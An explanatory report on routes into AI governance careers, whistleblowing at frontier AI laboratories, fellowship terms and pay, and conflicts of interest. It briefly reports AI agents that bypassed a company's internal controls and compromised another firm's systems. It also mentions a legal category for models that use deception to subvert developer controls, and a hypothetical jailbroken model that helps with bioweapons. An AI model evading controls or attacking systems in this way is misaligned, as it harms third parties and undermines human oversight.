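# Routes into AI governance and whistleblower protection at frontier AI laboratories

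## Why AI governance depends on people inside the companies

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of making and enforcing them. Much of it now concerns laboratories, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. People enter the field through fellowships, government posts, research institutes, testing organisations and the laboratories themselves. People inside a laboratory often learn of a danger before any regulator does, but reporting it may put their pay, shares or careers at risk. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser with non-public knowledge of a laboratory, and a whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

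### Who does the work

In the United States, state legislators have written most of the binding rules for frontier AI companies. Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, writes in the legal summary *United States* that in late 2026 the federal government still relied largely on voluntary safeguards, while several bipartisan bills waited in Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the same companies, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories; Meta declined to sign.

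Government agencies handle enforcement. Companies send incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services or the European AI Office, and officials there have to interpret them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are. Laboratories test their own models, and outside evaluators examine some of them, including METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Universities and research institutes work out which rules might help and how to apply them.

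The laboratories also employ policy and safety staff, who write their company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so these employees are drafting rules that the state can enforce. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast essay from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin defines the field more broadly to include journalists, advocates and employees who object to what their own company does, because he thinks events may move too fast for legislation.

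### The information gap

Almost all of these people depend on facts that start out inside a laboratory. Its staff see the test results, the incidents and the unreleased models first, while everyone else sees what the company chooses or is required to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on what they disclosed in 2024. The average score was only 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for what the companies did to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. These figures are two years old, and they measure disclosure rather than care, since a company can test thoroughly and publish nothing.

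Newer laws require companies to publish more, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that policymakers are short of information on how developers test and monitor their models. It also notes that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their safety frameworks, partly because such audits are not yet standardised.

SB 53 accepts that companies hold much of the technical expertise. It has them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the law a critical first step. It also lists what California still has to do, including strengthening the organisations that evaluate models and making sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

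Bommasani and colleagues argue, however, that developers alone cannot fully understand what they have built, and that independent researchers, who are far more numerous and varied than any company's team, can find what it misses. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this. In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that outside researchers have since identified more incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. But METR and a second group, Redwood Research, could examine the internal records of the attack because OpenAI gave them access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

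### How a dangerous test result could reach an official

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical case in which tests before release show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

The employees who run a safety test on a model are the first to know the result. They tell their managers, and the result goes to an internal body for a decision. At OpenAI in 2025 that body was the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Its members have to judge the result against the company's safety framework, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises as having two tiers. A model at the "High" tier needs security controls and safeguards. At "Critical", the company must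 halt further development until those protections meet a stated standard. The committee's choice of tier can therefore determine whether development has to stop, and nobody outside the committee need hear the argument. An outside evaluator may have seen the same behaviour, if the company supplied the model in time.

Officials may not hear about an alarming test result. Merken and Scarcella find no broad duty in United States law to disclose one. A company may have no clear obligation to make the result public unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific reporting rule.

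California goes further, but its deadlines run from incidents. A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Kodama and Chen list what counts:

- death or injury from loss of control over a model
- a catastrophic risk that has materialised
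- unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls

The bioweapon result appears to fit none of these, because so far nothing has happened. It could still appear in the risk assessments that large developers must publish, or in the summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the company writes both, and the summaries cover only the risks from its internal use of its models.

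That leaves the tester to act if the company releases the model anyway or publishes a reassuring account of it. She can press the point with her manager, use the anonymous internal channel that California requires large developers to run, or write to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. When LawAI devised the example, California law protected employees who reported a breach of some law, but releasing such a model might not have broken any. LawAI chose the example to show this gap, which SB 53 has since narrowed.

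### Three levels of whistleblowing

The tester's options fall into different levels of whistleblowing, according to who receives the report. An internal report goes to a manager, a safety committee, a hotline or the board. A report to an authority goes to a body with legal power over the company, such as an attorney general or the European AI Office, which runs an online tool for such reports. Public disclosure makes the matter known to everyone, usually through a journalist. The recipient can affect whether a report counts as a protected disclosure, which is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. A report that qualifies when it goes to an agency may not qualify when it goes to a newspaper.

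*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how people move between these levels. It uses 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries. At least 27 of the 30 people were insiders. Half made their first report internally, but by the last report more than 80% had gone to someone outside. The lists include only people whose warnings got through, not employees who told a manager, heard nothing and gave up, so the share of all warnings that never leave the organization is probably much higher than these cases suggest.

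A recent warning at OpenAI stalled at the first level. Two employees emailed a warning to top executives months before the company's agents went rogue, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes older complaints, some from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, that reached the board as well as senior managers. That account relies on five unnamed people, and an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily in its security program. Regulators could not see either set of warnings at the time, and outsiders cannot tell whether managers have set aside an internal report or never received one.

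### Leaks, dissent and espionage

People often confuse whistleblowing with other acts that carry information or criticism out of a company. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information. Someone who gives a reporter a product's launch date has leaked but is not a whistleblower, since the date reveals neither wrongdoing nor danger. An employee who hands a newspaper evidence of a hidden hazard may be doing both. Whether an act is a leak or whistleblowing is easy to dispute, even when no newspaper is involved. After three dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, the company cited the mishandling of sensitive information, while the former employees called this a pretext in public posts that reached KJZZ's readers.

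Laboratory staff can dissent openly without revealing secrets. When Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI team on the risks of powerful models, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had “taken a back seat to shiny products”, a criticism that disclosed no test result or document. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports the remark and the following month's Right to Warn letter, which several current OpenAI employees endorsed anonymously because they feared retaliation. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes the letter's description of laboratory staff as “among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public”.

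A spy takes secrets to benefit a rival or a foreign state and has no interest in getting a danger fixed. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that NDTV cites, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The alleged conduct is plainly different from the tester's letter to the Attorney General. Legislators have to distinguish spying from whistleblowing when they draft protections. LawAI points out that a law protecting every employee disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a competitor's model weights by hiring someone with access to them.

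### What the post decides

A person's job largely determines which of these acts they can attempt and what they risk by doing so. A researcher at an institute works mostly from published material and is fairly free to criticise it. An official may read company reports that the public never sees. An outside evaluator may get a model before release, though the laboratory decides how much access to give and may limit what the evaluator can publish. Laboratory staff see the most, but they also sign the most confidentiality agreements.

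Employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which they promise not to share specified non-public information. A non-disparagement clause goes further by barring criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Trade secret law applies in addition to the contract. It protects information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such secrecy as a main barrier to scrutiny and adds that whistleblowing has proved particularly effective where one side holds most of the information.

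A company also has leverage over former employees if it can cancel their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they have already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

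Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone because of a disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation; the figure is a range because some cases had incomplete records. Retaliation helps make a case famous, so the figure may be too high for whistleblowers in general, but it is still large enough to matter to anyone choosing an employer.

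People in this field also change jobs often, taking their knowledge and obligations with them. By the time the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others came out, one contributor had moved from the University of Oxford to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another had moved from Carnegie to Anthropic. Someone who moves from a laboratory into government may know which questions to ask but still have a duty to their former employer to keep the answers confidential.

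Legal protection can depend on an employee's job. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53's specific protection for reports of catastrophic danger covers California-based staff who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. A colleague without those responsibilities who reports the same danger generally needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or regulation to be protected.

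## Getting a first post in AI governance

People can enter AI governance in steps, starting with an introductory course, followed by a three-month fellowship, a placement in a legislature or agency, and then a longer-term post. A fellowship in this field is a paid, fixed-term position that combines work with training. Nobody has to take every step, and an official or lawyer with relevant experience may go straight to a permanent job.

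### How the route grew

GovAI, now an independent think tank, runs fellowships twice a year in both London and Washington. It began at Yale University in 2016, published its first research agenda in 2018, and became a non-profit in 2021. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes it as one of the first academic groups to study the policy implications of AI progress.

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, though AI is only one of its subjects. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* counts nearly 140 placements since 2015. Horizon places specialists in AI and biotechnology in government and think tanks. According to *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job advert on the recruitment site MisuJob, it had placed more than 80 people since 2022 and planned to add 35 in 2026, its largest cohort yet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think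 tank, is expanding too. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* has profiles of 28 people, and the institute expects to take up to 45 in spring 2027.

The field is still small. GovAI's two Washington cohorts, one IAPS round, Horizon and TechCongress together offer about 135 places a year, based on the latest figure for each. That total leaves out GovAI's London cohorts and many smaller programmes, but includes Horizon and TechCongress places that have little to do with AI. Not every programme has grown as planned. TechCongress aimed to recruit 20 people for 2026 but placed 15.

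### Courses and part-time projects

An introductory course is a cheap way to find out whether the work appeals. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* recommends BlueDot Impact's course on frontier AI governance, a Harvard curriculum on the same subject and the Center for AI Safety's course on ethics and society. It also suggests reading a think tank report and writing a short summary and response. This exercise is free and resembles the daily work of junior policy staff. SPAR and the Future Impact Group run supervised, part-time research projects open to applicants worldwide.

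Other part-time programmes suit people who already have a job in or near policy. GovAI runs a free 12-week course for staff in US government and think tanks, with three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions a week. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 to people who spend five months trying to get one policy idea adopted. Its current round runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

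A course can strengthen an application, though it does not lead directly to a post. Horizon accepts coursework, research projects, policy writing and deep self-study as evidence of expertise, alongside work experience.

### Three-month fellowships

At GovAI, research fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose a question with a supervisor. They might produce a report, a journal article or an op-ed. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* has no fixed entry requirements, but GovAI expects the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research or professional experience. The Washington fellowship also welcomes promising undergraduates.

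GovAI runs a separate track in London for people who do not want to do research. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, past fellows have organised a series of events, designed training for policymakers and built internal software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and other outside bodies propose some of the projects. GovAI lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement specialists among the people most in demand. Someone who has run events or managed budgets may therefore have a better chance than they expect.

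IAPS runs a similar programme, also with a research track and an applied track. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* starts with two weeks in Washington, after which fellows work there, in London or remotely. Applicants need neither technical expertise nor policy experience. One former fellow, Dave Banerjee, wrote a report on keeping AI systems free of tampering and secret loyalties, and is now a researcher at IAPS. Another, Sumaya Nur Adan, wrote or co-wrote commentary on the international network of AI safety institutes and later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship* lists less academic projects from earlier rounds, including a conference for 200 people and briefings for government officials.

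A three-month fellowship leaves little time to learn a field, finish a project and find a job. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks. IAPS does not give their reasons, but applicants should probably plan for a possible extension.

Immigration rules limit which fellowships many applicants can take. GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa for fellows in London, but its Washington fellows must already have the right to work in the United States. IAPS does not sponsor work visas, but it can employ remote fellows in many countries.

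GovAI and IAPS both test candidates on the work itself. GovAI starts with a written application and a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Those who pass do a paid work test at home, and the last stage is an interview with reference checks. IAPS sets a written task and a short recorded interview, followed by a live interview.

### Placements in legislatures and agencies

Horizon and TechCongress place people in the institutions that make and enforce the rules. Horizon pays the fellow's salary while the host office directs the work. Critics have objected to this arrangement because of who funds it.

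Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for 2027 fellows. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Past hosts include the Department of Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. According to an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, a fellow who stays for a second year can change institutions, for instance from a think tank to Congress.

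TechCongress looks for technical understanding and does not expect government experience. It has one track for early-career technologists and another for mid-career technologists, described in its *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and another three finding an office. They then research legislation, help prepare hearings and explain technology to other staff. TechCongress warns that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term. Fellows do not need a security clearance, but committees that require one may be reluctant to take them.

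In Europe, 80,000 Hours points applicants to the Talos Network's full-time fellowship. Its British suggestions include the policy streams at ERA Cambridge and Pivotal.

The terms below are for 2027 unless the table gives another year.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Places | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 | Not stated | No fixed requirements |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 | About 20 | People with the right to work in the US |
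| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000; $24,000 for senior fellows | Up to 45 | No fixed background |
| Horizon, junior | 6 months | $78,000 base salary | 35 across Horizon in 2026 | Usually under 3 years' work and no PhD |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 base salary | As above | Usually 3 or more years' work, or a PhD |
| Horizon, senior | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more | As above | Usually 12 or more years' work |
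| TechCongress, early career | About 10 months | $6,500 a month | 15 across both tracks in 2026 | US citizens and DACA recipients with 2 to 6 years' experience |
| TechCongress, senior | 12 months | $96,750 a year (2026 round) | As above | US citizens and DACA recipients with at least 8 years' experience |

DACA is a US programme that protects from deportation some people who came to the country as children. TechCongress counts years of graduate study as experience, and people with seven years of experience can apply to both of its tracks. Horizon's junior salary is presumably an annual rate, so a six-month term would pay about half of it.

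The short fellowships pay about as much per month as a congressional fellowship. IAPS and GovAI's Washington programme work out at between $6,000 and $8,000 a month, compared with $6,500 for an early-career TechCongress fellow. Horizon's middle level pays about $10,800 a month. But the short fellowships pay for only three months, while a placement can pay for a year or more.

Pay at IAPS has risen. A Rutgers listing gives $15,000 and $22,000 for the 2026 round. GovAI's London fellows will get £12,000 in winter 2027, the same amount that GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered. The 2027 calls from these programmes do not include applicant numbers, so nobody can work out an acceptance rate from them.

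### Direct hiring

Think tanks offer longer contracts to people who can already show good work. GovAI hires research fellows on renewable two-year contracts and asks for a record of useful research on AI governance. Its research scholars come for one year and have more freedom. Some have worked on secondment in governments, and others have helped shape AI companies' safety frameworks. GovAI also pays people a salary for a year to start a new organisation, with $150,000 in seed funding from its partners. RAND, a large policy research institute, runs a fellowship of a year or more in the United States and Britain.

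Civil servants can move into a government AI institute from another government job. Ben Carroll, one of IAPS's 2026 fellows, has led work on AI regulation in Britain's technology department and now handles national security policy at the AI Security Institute. Jack He, another fellow, helped set up Australia's AI Safety Institute from a post in the federal industry department. A junior job in the right ministry can therefore be a way in, though two careers are too few to show how common this route is.

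The EU AI Office, which mainly oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, employs lawyers, policy specialists and technical staff. GovAI's network includes people who have worked there. Outside evaluators need people who can design and run tests of models, and some applicants have created such jobs for themselves. For example, former participants in GovAI's programmes founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for frontier AI companies. The laboratories' policy teams recruit from the same pool, and GovAI lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers. People disagree about whether someone concerned about AI risk should work for one of these laboratories.

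### Law, policy, security and machine learning

Lawyers can enter AI governance through legal research. The Institute for Law & AI offers seasonal fellowships to lawyers and law students, and Jonathan Iwry spent a summer there before IAPS chose him for 2026. Newer laws also create plenty of work for people who can interpret statutes. TechCongress is a harder route for lawyers because it looks for people who understand how technology works, though a former engineer now at law school would qualify.

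People from policy usually know how to write a memo and how a ministry makes decisions, but may know little about how developers train and test models. GovAI's part-time course serves this group. IAPS regards government experience as a strong advantage and suggests its applied track for people who already have it.

Security specialists tend to arrive later in their careers. IAPS chose ten senior fellows for 2026, and at least seven had worked in the armed forces, defence, intelligence-related policy or diplomacy. They included a Marine Corps pilot and a former British vice consul in Hong Kong. Their knowledge is useful for work on chip export controls, AI-enabled cyberattacks and checking whether states comply with agreements. One scheme listed on Opportunity Desk offers $170,000 to over $200,000 for AI security work in US federal offices, typically to people with at least two to six years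 of relevant experience.

Machine learning engineers have knowledge that government offices often lack, but they have to explain it to people who don't read code. TechCongress scores applicants on this skill, which it calls “tech-translation”. Severin Field's career is one example of how an engineer might build a record. Before IAPS admitted him, he wrote a thesis on the inner workings of language models, worked at Intel and completed a fellowship at MATS, a research training programme. At IAPS he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI.

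Doing more than one programme, as Field did, is not unusual. At least five of the 28 people in the 2026 cohort had already taken part in another fellowship or course on AI safety or governance. For some people, then, a first fellowship leads to a second, which makes the path longer and more expensive than a single programme.

### A worked comparison for a mid-career engineer

Suppose an engineer with ten years' experience, who earns $180,000 a year, wants to move into AI governance in 2027. She is a US citizen, has never worked in policy, and is choosing between a remote fellowship at IAPS and a Horizon placement in Washington.

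For the comparison, suppose IAPS takes her as a senior fellow, she needs three months after either programme to find a policy job, and that job pays $120,000. The salaries and the length of the search are invented for illustration, and the sums leave out tax and living costs.

If she goes to IAPS, she leaves her job in late February and receives a total of $24,000 over about three months. She then has three months with no income, followed by six months at $10,000 a month. She earns $84,000 in the first year and spends half that year without a salary.

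With Horizon, she keeps her current job during the training and while she looks for a host. She resigns only when the placement starts, probably in the summer, so she has no gap in salary. She then earns $130,000 over 12 months, plus $17,000 towards benefits. But she has to move to Washington, and Horizon's relocation payment of up to $3,000 may not cover the full cost.

After a year, she would therefore have received $46,000 more through Horizon than through IAPS, before benefits. The advantage shrinks later because she still has to look for a job when the Horizon placement ends. Two years after leaving engineering, she would have received $220,000 through Horizon and $204,000 through IAPS.

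The length of the job search affects these totals more than the IAPS stipend does. If IAPS led straight to a job, her first-year income would be $114,000. A six-month search would cut it to $54,000. An extension at IAPS or Horizon's separate career accelerator might fill part of the gap. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes support for mid-career professionals who need to bridge a transition of three to 12 months. Unpaid leave would protect her best, since she could return to her old job if she didn't find a new one.

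Her chance of admission is unknown. If each programme accepted 5% of applicants like her, and the decisions were independent, she would have just under a 10% chance of at least one offer from two applications and about a 19% chance from four. The true gain from applying to more programmes is probably smaller, because they look for similar qualities and an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by others. Low odds are a reason to apply widely and to keep a part-time project going in case she gets no offers. They do not put her salary at risk, since she can wait for an offer before resigning.

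A Horizon fellow spends a year in an agency or a congressional office, which is closer to a government job than a remote research project with IAPS. IAPS would let an engineer stay at home, publish something under her own name and find out within three months whether she likes the work. It might be a reasonable choice if she has savings and doubts about policy. If she has a mortgage and already knows that she wants to work in government, Horizon is the better choice.

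### Why applications fail

Some applicants are ineligible. TechCongress does not count internships as work experience, and it rejects recent graduates who have a bachelor's degree but have never worked full-time. Others miss the deadlines, because programmes choose their fellows long before they start. TechCongress closed applications on 25 June 2026 for a January start, and GovAI closed on 12 July for its winter fellowships. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship 2027 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives 27 September as the deadline for a fellowship that begins in late February. Horizon applicants wait longest, from a deadline of 30 August to a placement the following summer.

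Generic writing is another common weakness. Khan, who manages programmes at TechCongress, says that selectors notice when applicants use AI to answer personal questions or to write large parts of their essays. TechCongress does not ban such tools, and she thinks they can help with brainstorming and editing. But selectors learn little about an applicant from an essay that any other applicant could have produced with the same models. This matters particularly at TechCongress because the first reviewers see no names and score each application on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technology, so a well-known name or a friend in the office cannot make up for a dull memo at that stage.

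Capable applicants can also choose the wrong track or project. GovAI's applied track suits people who want to run projects, and GovAI directs those who want to do policy research to its research track. It judges research candidates partly on whether they can tell which questions are feasible, so a very ambitious proposal may count against them. At IAPS, mentors have the final say on whether to work with a fellow, and most fellows join a mentor's existing work. An applicant who insists on a project that no mentor wants to supervise will be hard to place.

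Many suitable people never apply. Horizon believes that good candidates rule themselves out too quickly, and Khan has seen technologists assume that they need government experience. A programme with 15 places also has to reject some strong applicants. TechCongress gives no individual feedback on applications, so rejected applicants cannot easily tell whether they were unlucky or wrote a weak memo.

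### What placement figures can prove

Nearly 100% of Horizon's fellows find a host, though Horizon pays their salaries during the placement. Over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The alumni figure is more relevant to applicants, although it does not show how long people stayed in those jobs.

TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows remain in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in roles that involve more policy. It also states that no fellow has failed to find a placement, but it bases that on 95 fellows, and Khan's total is now nearly 140. GovAI and IAPS mostly list the organisations where their alumni have worked, without giving percentages. One of GovAI's lists combines alumni with affiliates and staff and covers any work experience, so it may include jobs they held before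 they came to GovAI.

None of this shows what would have happened without the fellowship, because the programmes choose people who already have strong prospects. The 2026 IAPS cohort included a former senior official in the US Army's civilian leadership and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, neither of whom needed a three-month fellowship to gain access to ministers. Carroll already works for the AI Security Institute. If he stays, IAPS could truthfully count him as an alumnus in government, though the fellowship did not get him the job. Calvin Duff, the former vice consul, completed a GovAI fellowship before joining IAPS, so both organisations could claim credit for whatever he does next.

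A fair test of a fellowship's effect would compare fellows with similar people who did not get in. Suppose 90 out of 100 fellows work in policy a year later, and so do 75 out of 100 finalists whom the programme narrowly rejected. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the fellowship would have made the difference for about 15 of the 100 fellows. A programme with more good finalists than places could fill its last few places by lottery and follow both those who were selected and those who were not for several years. Without such evidence, an applicant can learn more by asking recent fellows with a similar background what job they had before, how long they searched afterwards and who helped them find the next one.

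## Funding, job moves and conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private interest could affect how they do a job for others, even if they behave well. In AI governance, this interest is often a salary that depends on a donor, shares in a laboratory, or the hope of a job at one.

Donors can influence policy advice by choosing whom to fund, and rarely need to pay for a particular conclusion. A donor who believes that AI could cause human extinction will tend to fund people who want to study that danger, and staff in the offices that host them then hear more about extinction than about problems such as biased hiring software. The advice as a whole may be lopsided even if every memo is honest. A researcher whose grant is up for renewal may also drop a criticism of the donor without being asked. Similarly, an official who hopes to join a laboratory next year has a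 reason to go easy on it now. Checking someone's published work for errors will therefore miss much of the bias. It also helps to find out who pays them, what else the payer owns and which subjects they avoid.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

The best-known dispute concerns the money behind Horizon's fellowships. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Each of the three senators who led the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight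 from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for work on advanced AI.

Critics objected to both the fellows' priorities and the source of the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on distant dangers would push aside concerns about bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench a few large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft legislation on subjects where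 their backers could gain.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said that the OpenAI grant was not an equity investment and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. The spokesperson also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest laboratories but not their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

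Bordelon shows that the fellows had access, but he does not trace any line of a bill to them. Several offices said senior staff supervised their fellows or the senator made the decisions, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. The evidence on screening is mixed. According to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

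Moskovitz's pledge addresses personal profit, though a more valuable Anthropic would still leave him with more money to give away. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on proof that a fellow changed a bill, because outsiders can seldom see that kind of influence. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for the more modest step of fully disclosing where the fellows came from.

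### What has changed since 2023

Congress did not adopt the licensing plan. Horizon's stated funding rules are fairly strict. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. It also says it takes no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). But this does not exclude gifts from people who own shares in the corporations.

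Outsiders still cannot tell how much of Horizon's money comes from such people. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports a gift of $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna run. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift would cover more than four years at that rate. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds. Donors recommend grants from these funds, but the recipient's public filings name only the manager.

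Horizon and Open Philanthropy defended themselves in 2023 by pointing to similar programmes at TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists grants of $240,000 and $150,000 from Horizon to these two organisations. An applicant who wants to avoid Horizon's donors would therefore have to check where a programme's funders get their own money.

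Criticism now also comes from the right. The Washington Examiner focuses on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Effective altruism is a movement that uses reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and Moskovitz has identified with it. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for these chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A person close to Horizon said that its fellows disagree about export controls. The newspaper counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

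By September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a way to discredit worries about AI risk before they lead to legislation. But a strong opinion about AI risk is not a conflict of interest, and attacks on a movement are not evidence of whether a particular fellow stood to gain.

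### Four careers

Jason Matheny oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and Matheny recommended licensing to Congress. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. A RAND spokesperson told Bordelon that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny was a “financially disinterested trustee”. That answers the objection about a financial conflict, but he was still advising Congress on how to regulate laboratories while helping to oversee one.

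Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, went from policy research to a laboratory. He co-led the 2025 California report on frontier AI policy, which informed SB 53, a bill Anthropic endorsed. He joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026, while he was running the Carnegie Endowment. He left Carnegie in July, and in August Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Readers of the report may want to know about this move, though nothing in the sequence shows that he wrote the report with a job in mind, and SB 53 imposes duties on his new employer.

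Dean Ball helped to publish the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 while working at the White House, then returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026) reports that he was due to join OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team on catastrophic risk, the labour market and relations between laboratories and governments. The team covers the company's internal governance as well as public policy.

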